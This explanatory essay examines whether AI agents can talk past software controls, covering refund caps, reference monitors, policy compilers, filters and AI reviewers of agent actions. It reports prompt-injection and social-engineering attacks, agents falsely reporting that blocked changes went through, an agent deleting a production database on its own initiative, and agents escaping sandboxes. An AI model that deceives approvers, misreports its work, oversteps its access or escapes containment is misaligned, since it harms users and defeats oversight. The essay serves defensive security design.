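# Can an AI agent talk its way past controls it cannot modify?

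## The claim that words cannot move an infrastructure control

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions through software tools as well as writing text. Companies connect agents to their payment systems, customer records and cloud accounts, and limit what they do there with controls. A control is anything that can stop an agent's action or make it wait for permission. Many engineers hold that if ordinary software outside the model enforces a limit, neither the agent nor anyone talking to it can argue the limit away. That is mostly true of the software, but whether it is true of the whole system depends on which people and programs can override the software and what leads them to do so.

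Suppose a shop's support agent handles refunds, and the shop wants no refund above $100. The shop can write that limit into the agent's prompt, the text the model receives before each conversation. The limit is then an instruction, a rule given to the model in words, which it may or may not follow. Or the shop can set the limit in the payment system, which then rejects any refund above $100. This is an infrastructure-level control, meaning that software or hardware outside the model enforces it. Network rules, access permissions and spending caps are also infrastructure-level controls.

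A customer writes that a $1,200 order never arrived, that a manager has already promised a refund, and that the rent is due tomorrow. The shop's instruction and the customer's story both reach the model as text, and the model uses both to decide what to do next. A persuasive enough story can lead it to request a $1,200 refund. If the instruction is the only limit, the customer gets the money. If the cap is in the payment system, the agent may send the same request, but the system checks only the amount against the $100 cap, not the customer's story, and rejects it.

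*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) simulated nearly this case. A user asked for an immediate $1,200 refund where the limit was $500, and six models each had ten tries under each setup. Given a refund tool with no limit of its own, the models paid out in 54 of 60 trials. Putting the support policy in a specialist's prompt helped, and the models paid nothing and escalated the request in 57 of 60 trials under one arrangement and 54 of 60 under another. With an enforced cap, no refund above $500 went through, though in nine trials the agent paid out $500 that nobody had asked for. The team works for Skilder, which sells this kind of control, and the cap had an over-limit request to block in only one of its 60 trials. The better reason to trust the cap is that anyone can read the rule and see that it blocks a $1,200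 refund.

A refund cap also does not stop an agent from promising a refund. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 current models in a simulated company, behind a gateway that let no change take effect. On the refund and order tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 committed a violation in 12 of 18 runs and GPT-6 Astra in none of 18. A violation on these tasks could be promising a refund that the policy ruled out, or reporting that a blocked reply had been sent. Across all the tasks, false claims were the most common fault, occurring in 290 of 2,304 runs. Typically, the gateway refused a change and the model then told a customer or colleague that the change had been made. The gateway also blocked the agents' messages to customers, which a refund cap would not do.

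### How engineers put the claim

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) gives the fullest version of the reasoning. Prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it, to make the model act against its user's wishes. Early examples were blunt commands hidden in web pages. OpenAI says the ones that work now look more like social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring a person into granting access or taking an action. Outside researchers reported one in 2025 that was written as an ordinary work email and succeeded half the time in testing. A filter that screens incoming text has to detect deception, often without the context that would expose it. A few months before publishing this, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved (Fortune, 2025).

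OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker whom an employer trusts to give refunds and gift cards for the right reasons, but who deals all day with people who may lie or make threats. The employer gives the worker rules but expects some customers to mislead the worker anyway. So deterministic systems, which always give the same answer to the same input, limit how much the worker can refund. The employer needs those limits whether the worker is a human or an AI, and OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a human in the same position should have.

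Silverlock puts it more bluntly in *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the network company Cloudflare: "A boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary." In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives a sample rule that allows refunds only below $500 and adds, "No errant prompt, context, or memory can bypass this policy." *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) says that an attacker cannot "convince" the security layer to ignore its rules.

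*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of assurance. The first, based on training or filters, is that the model is unlikely to obey an attacker. This assurance weakens as the attacker keeps trying. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in one benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. The second, based on an outside check, is that the set of permitted actions is limited whatever the model has been talked into, and further attempts don't change that limit.

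*Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (2026) tests fairly directly the difference between stating a rule in prose and enforcing it in code. Models handled requests to unlock something, and the researchers supplied the same conditions first as prose and then as fixed code. Given the full policy as prose, the models let through 25% of attacks on average, and the weakest let through 88%. The code admitted none of 5,550 unauthorised requests and all 3,960 authorised ones. In 177 of 183 wrongful unlocks, the model had already looked up the fact that should have stopped it, so missing information does not explain the gap.

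### Four premises

None of these engineers lays the claim out as an argument. The following is a reconstruction, and it takes four premises to get from "software enforces this limit" to "words cannot move it":

1. The control decides from facts that the agent's words cannot alter.
2. Every route to the protected action passes through the control.
3. The agent cannot change the control or its rules.
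4. Nobody who can change the control, open it or act in the agent's place will do so because of the agent's words.

The refund cap meets premise 1 even though the agent writes the amount, because the payment system pays out the same figure that it checks, so a false figure gains nothing. If the rule instead allowed $500 for goods that arrived damaged, and the agent filled in the box marked "damaged", the rule would still be deterministic, but its result would depend on the agent's unverified claim. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* separates the two kinds of input in a discount rule. The customer's tier comes from a signed token that the model cannot alter, while the order quantity comes from the model's own request. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) advises treating whatever the model sends as a proposal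 and looking up the deciding facts again in authoritative records.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test shop that sends refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card. A scripted customer who had paid by credit card pressed for a PayPal refund and threatened to complain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send the money to PayPal, although the rule was in its prompt. When software compared the request with the payment method on the order record, the PayPal refund did not happen, and the agent passed the case to a human. Across all tests, the model's compliance with such rules rose from 77.4% to 100%.

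Premise 1 also explains why engineers are wary of free text, where the requester chooses the wording, unlike fixed fields such as an amount or an account number. A sample test in AWS documentation sends a $750 refund request with "Defective product" as the reason, and the request is expected to be denied because of the amount. An O'Reilly article points out that a request written in prose needs another language model to interpret it, which brings back the uncertainty.

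Failures of premise 2 are harder to notice. If the shop's agent can also issue gift cards, a cap on refunds doesn't limit those, and if the payment system checks each refund separately, the agent can pay out $1,200 in twelve refunds of $100. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026) describes the same gap with purchase orders that each fall below the approval threshold, and proposes keeping a running total. Brooker proposes a tighter rule that allows one refund per order, no larger than the purchase price. To block other routes, Brooker's design runs the agent in an environment whose network lets traffic out only through the gateway that applies the rules. Silverlock qualifies the slogan by saying that the guarantee depends on traffic being unable to bypass the checks.

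Premise 3 requires that the agent have neither a password that opens the payment settings nor write access to the file where the rules are stored. In Silverlock's design, a task's permissions can only shrink while the task runs, and any approved expansion applies to later tasks. A check that nothing can bypass or tamper with is close to what security theorists call a reference monitor. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that this whole approach is only as good as the rules it enforces. If somebody enters a payment limit of $1,000 instead of $100, the system will enforce the wrong limit.

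Premise 4 is the one the usual statement of the claim leaves out. It concerns gatekeepers, the people or programs whose decisions can open a control. In the shop, a supervisor is an approver, who can allow a larger refund in a single case. An administrator in the finance department has permission to raise the cap. An operator, one of the staff who run the agent and the systems around it, can log in and make the payment by hand. A help desk that resets the wrong person's password can let a stranger do any of these things. If the supervisor approves the $1,200 because the agent's summary of the case was moving but wrong, the payment system has worked exactly as the shop built it to, and the customer's story has still led to the payment.

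To extend OpenAI's comparison, a human worker who reaches the refund limit takes the case to a manager, and a worker who believes the customer's false story will repeat it with conviction. Agent designs use the same arrangement. O'Reilly's sample rule for an invoice-paying agent rejects payments above $50,000 and sends others above $10,000 to a person, but the article does not address whether that person could be persuaded. AWS documentation shows a deterministic rule that permits a share sale only if a matching approval came within the past hour, so the outcome still depends on somebody's decision. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* relies on people more heavily, reserving human approval for questions about what content means, which fixed rules cannot settle. It does propose a hard limit on how many approval requests the agent can send.

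Administrators also get requests, though more slowly. Silverlock describes a review process that looks for overly narrow permissions. When the same refusal keeps turning up alongside failed work, the system proposes a wider grant and attaches the evidence for the policy's owner to read. Silverlock warns that an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine.

Anthropic comes closest to stating premise 4 outright. Its coding tool, Claude Code, runs commands inside a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer, and a separate process outside the sandbox decides whether it applies to each command. Anthropic writes that a persuasive injected prompt, or a tired user clicking "approve", can get that process to run a command without the sandbox. The first version of another product, Claude Cowork, put the whole agent inside a virtual machine and left no component outside with the authority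 to grant an exception. Having no component that rules on individual commands is safer than having one that rules carefully. However, the user still chose which folders the virtual machine could reach, and could add another.

### Whether an agent can, and whether it would

Premise 4 raises two separate questions, whether an agent could persuade a given gatekeeper and whether it would try. The first depends on how persuasive the agent's writing is, and at least as much on how much time the gatekeeper has and whether the gatekeeper can check the agent's account independently. The second depends on the agent's training, its task and who supplies the text it reads. A model that never pressures anyone in tests may still be able to persuade its overseers, though it may never try. Anthropic similarly says that training and prompts shape what an agent tends to do but leave open what it is capable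 of doing. It also reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task. This is some evidence that they are ready to get around obstacles, but little evidence about persuasion, since no gatekeeper had to agree.

An agent can mislead a gatekeeper without trying to, so its intent matters less than it first seems. One of Sadon and colleagues' tasks included planted chat messages with the false claim that a closed support ticket had been reopened. The ticketing system showed no reopening, yet 16 of the 19 models reported the ticket as open, in 47 of 57 runs. If a customer told that lie to get a refund, the agent's report would mislead the supervisor who had to approve the refund, even though the agent had not lied. The supervisor would see the discrepancy immediately by opening the ticketing system. This is independent verification, which means checking a request through a channel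 that the requester does not control. It works equally well whether or not the agent intended to deceive.

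## Controls that decide without reading the agent's words

The first three premises concern only software, and security engineers worked on them long before anyone built an AI agent. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Guards and locked doors could keep strangers away, but they could not stop a user who had a legitimate account, could write programs and meant harm. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported what a panel of specialists thought a defence against that user would need. An AI agent is in much the same position. It has valid credentials and can run commands, and whoever writes the text it reads may mean harm even if the agent does not.

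### The reference monitor

The panel proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can be a table in which each row is a subject, meaning a user or a program acting for one, and each column is an object, such as a file. Each cell lists the actions that the subject may take on the object, for example "read" but not "write". The table has no place for reasons, so a user's reason for a request doesn't affect the decision.

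Anderson required that nobody can tamper with the mechanism, that the system always invokes it, and that it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The first requirement is premise 3 and the second is premise 2. The third gives people grounds for believing that the other two hold. Anderson had little faith in the usual alternative, hiring a team to attack the system. In 1972 no known team had failed to break in, but a break-in reveals only some of the flaws, and a failed attempt would not show whether the system was secure.

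Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial machine of the day, the HIS 635, with its operating system GCOS III. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. To do anything useful, such as reading a file, the program had to call the operating system, and most of the operating system ran with that check switched off, so the machine did not always invoke it. Treating the whole operating system as the mechanism would not have met the requirements either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. Attackers had already broken into it several times.

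In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder turned the second requirement into a general principle called complete mediation, which requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized. They paired it with the principle that a system should decide based on what it permits rather than what it excludes. The shop with a cap on refunds and no cap on gift cards shows why both matter. If the shop only lists forbidden actions, the agent can issue a gift card because nobody thought to forbid it. A list of permitted actions would block the gift card until somebody added it.

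Anderson also noted that the concept assumes, but does not ensure, that the system has correctly identified the user, that nobody can physically remove the disks, and that nobody can interfere with the lines between the user and the machine. The first assumption matters most for agents, because a monitor that misidentifies who is making a request will apply the wrong row of the table.

### Two requests that differ only in wording

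It helps to write the control as a function:

decision = f(subject, action, object, recorded state)

In the refund example, the subject is the support agent, the action is a refund of $1,200, the object is the order, and the recorded state includes whatever the shop has already paid back on it. The customer's story is not an input. If two requests have the same subject, action and object and arrive when the records are in the same state, the function receives the same four inputs, even if one request comes with a heartbreaking explanation and the other with none. A function always gives the same output for the same inputs, so both requests get the same answer, however well the explanation is written.

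The control's inputs have to include recorded state, or the agent could get past it by splitting one large refund into many small ones. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) makes the same case for coding agents, which chain many tools together while they run. But once the decision depends on records, it matters how the information in them got there.

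*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines the idea exactly and calls it noninterference. As researchers at SRI, where the theory began, explain it, one part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing the first part does can influence what the second part later sees. Formally, there is no interference if, for every possible history of inputs to the system, deleting all the inputs that came from the first part and running the system again leaves the outputs the second part sees unchanged.

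An agent's request as a whole should not pass this test, because asking for $80 instead of $800 should change the control's decision. The engineers' claim needs a narrower test that removes only the free text from every request in a history and leaves the amounts, account numbers and order of events unchanged. If the control makes the same decisions with and without that text, for every possible history, then wording has no influence on it.

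This standard is stricter than the one in the argument about two requests. Suppose a control releases customer data only when the ticket system shows an approval. The control does not read the agent's justification, but a manager does and approves the ticket because of it. If the history is rerun with the justification blanked out, the manager may well refuse, and the control would then withhold the data. The history as a whole therefore depends on the agent's wording, even though the control ignores that wording in every single decision.

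Designers often want this, because they put the manager there to use judgement. John Rushby's 1992 report for SRI extended noninterference to cover it. Reid's *Noninterference, transitivity, and channel-control security policies*, a set of reading notes on that report, describes this as apparently the accepted extension. Under such a policy the agent may influence the manager and the manager may influence the control, but the agent may not influence the control directly. A proof that the shop's system satisfies the policy would show that the agent can influence the control only through the manager, but not how easily the manager gives in, which is the subject of premise 4.

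Nor does noninterference make a rule sensible. A control that refuses everything passes the test, and so does one that approves everything.

### A policy compiler, step by step

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, built this kind of reference monitor for agents. Their program takes an existing agent system and a set of formal rules, and produces the same system with a check before every action. They published it in February as PCAS. In an October revision, they renamed the system FORGE, tested it much more widely and reported more modest results.

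The system represents events as a graph. An event is a message, an agent's stated intention to call a tool, or the result that a tool returned. Arrows run from each event to the later events that depended on it. Suppose one agent reads a file from an outside company, writes a summary and passes it to a second agent, which then tries to email somebody. The graph links the attempted email to the summary and the summary to the file. An ordinary log would list the same events in time order, but with several agents working at once, it would not show which agent had seen what. Only trusted software outside the agents can add to the graph.

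The rules are in a variant of Datalog, an old and deliberately limited logic language in which every evaluation is sure to finish. A rule states that one fact holds if certain others do. Two rules are enough to follow a chain of influence of any length, reading ":-" as "if":

```
Depends(x, y) :- Edge(y, x).
Depends(x, y) :- Depends(x, z), Edge(y, z).
```

The first means that x depends on y if an arrow runs from y to x. The second means that x also depends on everything its dependencies depend on. A company can then write a rule that blocks any email to an outside address if the attempt to send it depends on both an untrusted file and sensitive data. The rule applies in the example above even though the second agent never opened the file.

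An agent can state that it wants to call a tool, and the system records the statement without blocking it. Before the tool runs, the monitor collects every event that the call depends on and evaluates the rules. The tool runs if the requester has proved its identity, at least one rule allows the call and no rule denies it. Otherwise the tool does not run, and the agent receives a message explaining which condition failed and what would satisfy it. The agent can then try something else.

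Palumbo and colleagues assume that the agent may behave in any way, but they require every action to pass through the check and the graph to record accurately what influenced what. An agent that can run arbitrary code may be able to communicate through channels the system does not monitor, so neither condition is guaranteed unless the agent runs in a sandbox. As for Anderson's third requirement, people can read and test the rules, but the team has left a machine-checked proof of the compiler's correctness to future work.

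The simplest of the February tests gave an assistant, built on the small model GPT-4.1-mini, access to classified files and email. One file contained planted text falsely claiming that executives had approved sending secret merger plans to an outside address. With only a prompt forbidding leaks, the assistant sent the plans in all five trials. When a monitor enforced the rules, the plans were never sent under any of three configurations. In one configuration, the assistant read the plans and tried eight times to email them out, and the monitor refused each time because the recipient's clearance was too low. That rule did not take the claim of executive approval as an input, so deceiving the assistant did not affect the monitor's decision.

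In tests with simulated airline and retail customers, the February paper reports that success rose from 48% without enforcement to 93% with it, across 90 runs under each condition with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. None of the six failures under enforcement involved a broken rule. However, the runs covered only six tasks, which the team chose because they tended to provoke violations. The October revision is a better guide to what enforcement adds in ordinary work, because the team ran all 164 tasks in the two domains, with nearly 2,000 trials under each condition. Success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks.

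Among the airline cases in which the monitor refused at least one action, success rose from 38.6% without enforcement to 69.7% with it. In the remaining cases, success was 84.8% with or without enforcement. Some violations don't show up in success rates. In 17 of the retail trials without enforcement, the agent broke the shop's rules by looking up products before the customer had logged in, and 13 of those trials still got full marks because the final order was correct.

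Enforcing rules on an agent can reduce the number of ordinary tasks it completes. The researchers tested GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt injection attacks, and reminded the model of the user's request after each batch of tool results. Attacks succeeded 14.1% of the time without the rules and 0.9% with them, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed with no attack under way fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. The model dates from August 2024, and a newer one might recover better from being refused, though the tests don't show that.

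Most of that 0.9% consisted of attempts that the monitor had blocked but the benchmark counted as successes. Ten of the 4,745 attacks achieved their aim. In all ten, the attacker wanted the agent to recommend a certain hotel, and the agent named it in its final answer to the user. The agent made no tool call, so there was nothing for the monitor to block. A user who books the hotel on that advice does what the attacker wanted, even though the system enforced all its rules.

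The rules can also be wrong. Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a lecture on Goguen and Meseguer's paper, divides the work of defining security into four stages: working out what a community needs, expressing it as a formal requirement, modeling the system, and verifying it. Even a perfect verification won't catch a mistake in the formal requirement. Palumbo and colleagues ran into this problem when they had a language model translate the airline's written policy into rules five times. All five translations agreed with an AI judge on every decision in the recorded test conversations, but one of them then refused a legitimate cancellation in all five trials of a new task. The recordings contained no cancellation that should have been allowed, so a rule that refused every cancellation would have looked correct.

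### Fields that the agent fills in

A rule can give the same answer every time and still depend on wording. The event graph stores the text of messages, and rules can use that text, as some of the airline rules do. In two of the February tasks, customers wanted to cancel for reasons the airline does not accept, and they rephrased the request or kept insisting. A small program extracted the customer's reason from the conversation, and the rule refused cancellations for an accidental booking or a social event. All 30 runs with enforcement succeeded, compared with 2 of 30 without it.

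Palumbo and colleagues put this down to the rules examining the whole conversation, however the customer frames the request. Their own October revision gives some reason for doubt, because it reports that the program for recognising reasons missed the phrasing in one of the test tasks. The revised rules rely much more on the reservation itself. A business-class ticket, a booking made within the past 24 hours or a flight that the airline cancelled is enough to allow cancellation. The remaining ground is travel insurance combined with illness or bad weather. The reservation shows whether the customer has insurance, but the illness comes from the conversation. An insured customer who claims to be ill can open this control by saying so, and the rule that lets it happen is fully deterministic. (Another of the revised rules, for a different system, asks a language model to judge a reply, which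 the team itself calls inherently probabilistic.)

Replacing free text with a menu does not solve this. Suppose a hospital's system opens a patient's file whenever the "purpose" field contains "treatment", and the agent picks the entry from a list. The control passes the blanking test because there is no free text to blank, yet one false entry opens any file in the hospital. It would be odd to call this persuasion, since the system doesn't evaluate the claim and the agent's eloquence makes no difference. But it hardly protects patients any better, and it may protect them less than a receptionist who might question the request.

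A "ticket approved" field that the agent fills in itself has the same weakness as "purpose". Both are claims about the world outside the request, and the action goes ahead even if they are false, so both fail premise 1, as the "damaged" box on the refund form did.

"Ticket approved" is the easier of the two to repair, because the approval is recorded somewhere else. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that the system can accept as incontestable proof that whoever presents it is authorized to have access. An agent that enters "approved" in a field is only stating that such a ticket exists. The control can look for the ticket itself in a record the agent cannot write to.

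Palumbo and colleagues give two examples. In one, an agent may share details of an unreleased product with a client only if a vice president has approved. The rule checks the graph for an approval event recorded by trusted software, and the agent cannot create that event by rewording its reply. In the other, a coding agent may not publish its changes until security scanners have passed every edit. The agent writes a search feature with a serious security hole, runs its ordinary tests, which pass, and tries to publish. The monitor blocks this because no scan has covered the edit. The scan then finds the hole, the agent repairs it, and the next attempt succeeds. The agent could not have published by claiming that the scan had gone well, because the rule uses the scanner's own output and only counts scans run after the edit. The rule cannot catch flaws that the scanner misses.

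A genuine approval of one action can satisfy a rule meant to check approval of another. The revised airline rules require the customer to confirm before the agent changes a booking, but they accept any earlier confirmation in the conversation, even one for a different reservation. The retail rules are stricter. They accept an earlier confirmation only if it was for the same order and what the agent proposed matches what it is now trying to do.

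How an agent gets approval also matters. In a third case study, agents researching drug side effects had to register with a supervisor before querying a US Food and Drug Administration database. Without enforcement they made 42 unauthorised queries in 15 trials, and with enforcement they made none. But the supervisor was a tool that refused the first request and granted a later one, and the monitor's refusal message included instructions to keep asking until the request succeeded. The experiment shows that software can make an agent get approval first, but it did not test whether the approval step would block any agent. Enforcing the same rule with a careless human supervisor would also result in no unauthorised queries.

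"Purpose" is harder to fix because no system records what an agent intends. The hospital could replace it with a fact someone else entered, such as an appointment today between this patient and the doctor the agent works for. This check would reject some legitimate requests, so the hospital would need a way to handle them, probably through a person. If the hospital can't find such a fact, it can keep the field for auditors to review later, but it should not grant access based on it.

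### Failures in which nobody was persuaded

No argument took place in some incidents where an agent appears to have talked its way past a control. In 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, as ITPro reported in *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe a startup's database*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment. According to the founder, Jer Crane, it found a mismatched credential and decided on its own to fix the problem. It used an access token to send a single command to Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems, and the command deleted the database and the backups stored on the same volume.

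Railway's software accepted a valid token without requiring confirmation, and no employee of either company saw the deletion request before it took effect. The agent later said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment, and it admitted breaking the principles it had been given. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence of what caused its action, but this account is fairly good evidence that the agent had instructions against such actions and that they failed to prevent this one.

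Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but only if they deleted it through the company's dashboard. The same deletion sent by a program was immediate and permanent. This failure of complete mediation is easy to overlook because the safeguard works whenever a person tries it. ITPro reports that Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour window to commands from programs. The window would have made the mistake reversible, but a token valid only for the test environment would have prevented it.

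*AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that in July 2026, agents OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. This time there was a control, but its software failed, and nothing in the article suggests that any employee agreed to let the agents out. Anderson's third requirement addresses this kind of failure. Software that isolates a program from the network is often large, and the larger it is, the harder it is to be sure that no way around it remains.

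## Controls that are themselves language models

Suppose the shop puts a second language model between the support agent and the payment system, and has it approve refunds above $100 whenever the reason is good enough. The agent cannot edit this model or its prompt, and no refund can go around it, so premises 2 and 3 hold. Premise 1 fails because the model judges the reason it is given, so the agent can still influence the decision through what it writes. If the shop reran a day's requests with the customers' stories blanked out, some of the decisions would change.

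Language models used as controls include input filters, which screen text before an agent acts on it, and AI reviewers, which allow or refuse individual actions as a human approver would. An agent can also be a control itself if it has authority over a mailbox, a set of files or customers' accounts (as with Meta's support assistant) and decides whether to use that authority for whoever is asking.

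### Filters and Vassilev's proof

People can phrase a forbidden request in endlessly many ways, and a filter has to recognise them all. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that no finite set of guardrails can do it. Vassilev is a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the journal IEEE Security & Privacy published the paper in May 2026. The argument adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable, in a version that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. It runs as follows:

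1. A policy forbids certain prompts, and there are infinitely many of them. If there were a longest one, somebody could put a harmless sentence in front of it and get a longer prompt that asks for the same thing.
2. A checker is a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. Take the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". Roughly, this means that x has too little pattern for a short program to generate it.
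3. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
4. Now write a program that works through every forbidden prompt and every possible proof, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement. The number n appears in this program once and takes up about log₂ n bits, while the rest has a fixed length. If n is large enough, the whole program is far shorter than n bits.
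5. If that program ever output a prompt, a short program would have produced something that the checker had just verified no short program can produce. So it never outputs anything. The checker cannot verify the statement for any forbidden prompt, although the statement is true of infinitely many.

The five steps do not establish Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The checker cannot prove that a prompt is hard to compress, but a filter can block the prompt without such a proof. Step 4 even assumes a way of listing the forbidden prompts, which is most of what a filter needs. The conclusion also has simple counterexamples, such as a filter that blocks every prompt or one that accepts only three fixed questions with safe answers.

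The conclusion is still good advice about any filter that must let ordinary language through and judge its meaning. A question about how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief, and the words alone may not show which. Vassilev also cites a large public competition in which prompt-based attacks on agents succeeded nearly every time, which is better evidence than the theorem. A second theorem covers real models, which accept prompts of limited length, but the limits are so large that nobody could test every prompt that fits.

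Vassilev assumes that attacks arrive as free text and considers systems holding information that people might extract by prompting, but still counts access permissions, approval workflows and network protections among the guardrails. In a NIST announcement, Vassilev says that some prompt can potentially defeat "any defensive infrastructure that you have built around your AI system." This claim is too broad, because the argument does not apply to a control that takes no free text, such as the shop's refund cap.

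NIST recommends constantly searching for prompts that get past filters, regularly updating the filters to block them, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when one succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new way in take more resources than attackers have.

### Reviewers that approve actions

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both began letting a model approve their coding agents' riskier actions in place of the user. OpenAI's agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox and needs approval to do anything outside it. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for this feature, explains that the sandbox and its network and file limits stay the same and only the reviewer changes. The sandbox is still an infrastructure-level control, but a language model can now approve exceptions to it.

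*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 within the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

Anthropic's version for Claude Code, called auto mode, became the default for individual and team subscribers in August. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it works. The agent can read files and edit those in the user's own project without review. For most other actions, a model compares the proposed action with the user's request and with a list of more than 20 kinds of action to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage or switching off logs. A separate filter scans the files and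 web pages the agent reads and attaches a warning to anything that looks like a prompt injection.

An advantage of using a model as the reviewer is that its designers control what it reads. Anthropic's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Software removes everything the agent wrote about those actions, along with the contents of the files and pages the agent had read. Otherwise, Anthropic says, the agent might "talk the classifier into making a bad call". Anthropic also tested a reviewer that received the agent's messages and the tool results, and it was worse at catching actions that overstepped the user's request. A reviewer that received only the actions let the fewest dangerous ones through but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), 15 language models acting as approvers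 caught 98% of bad requests when trusted software wrote the description and 30% when the requesting agent wrote it.

Even with the agent's explanations removed, the reviewer can still see text the agent wrote inside its commands. The agent can also hand work to another agent. Its instruction then takes the place of the user's message, so the task looks as if the user had authorised it. Anthropic therefore has the reviewer check the handover as well, while it is still clear that the agent, not the user, chose the task.

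An AI reviewer also doesn't lose accuracy through fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions, each with one permission request replaced by a clearly dangerous command. The AI reviewer blocked 937 of those commands (89%) and did as well late in a session as early on. The testers caught 13.6% and got worse as the requests accumulated.

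Developers can attack a model thousands of times, repair it and attack it again. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and gave Anthropic the ones that got past its reviewer model. After Anthropic repaired the reviewer, Apollo tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Overall, the miss rate on these new attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

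It is harder to tell how much the reviewer adds against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average with auto mode off, so the agents were doing nearly all of the resisting themselves. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the difference was larger. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the agent had full access and 5.83% of the time when it had the sandbox and the reviewer. (OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer.)

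All of these tests involved actions that were fairly clearly wrong. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, instead gave Claude Code 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the target, the scope or the acceptable risk was not. The reviewers' miss rates vary enormously with the kind of test:

| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions allowed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
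| Anthropic's | 52 real actions that overstepped the user's request | 17% | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's | 1,000 generated attempts to send data outside | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's | Actions following 128 ambiguous requests | 81% | Ji and colleagues |
| OpenAI's | Generated cases of overstepping | 9.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |
| OpenAI's | Generated prompt injections aimed at running code, stealing secrets or uploading data | 0.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |
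| OpenAI's | The same, plus injections aimed at deleting or altering data | 9.8% | Trębacz and colleagues |

The 81% is partly a failure of premise 2, because many of the risky actions were edits to the project's own files, which never reached the reviewer. Anthropic exempts these edits because developers can inspect them through version control, the system that records every change to the code. The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate for actions like these could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Trębacz and colleagues think that most of the additional misses in the last row were too minor to need blocking.

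Anthropic's reviewer could have caught more overstepping actions if Anthropic had accepted more unnecessary blocks. The reviewer's first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. On its own, this stage missed 6.6% of overstepping actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. A second stage reasons at length about whatever the first has flagged. Adding it cut unnecessary blocks to 0.4% of 10,000 real actions but raised misses to 17%.

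In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the record of earlier work. The user was honest and the agent was trying to help, but the control still failed because the reviewer did not check how much the user had agreed to. The airline's cancellation rule had a similar weakness, since it relied on the conversation to establish that the customer was ill.

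Anthropic has since made user consent irrelevant to some decisions. The reviewer is now supposed to block actions that send secrets or private code outside, even if the user asks for them. To do so anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. The reviewer still has to decide whether an action belongs in that category, but it now has better information because it checks whether the code's destination is public or private.

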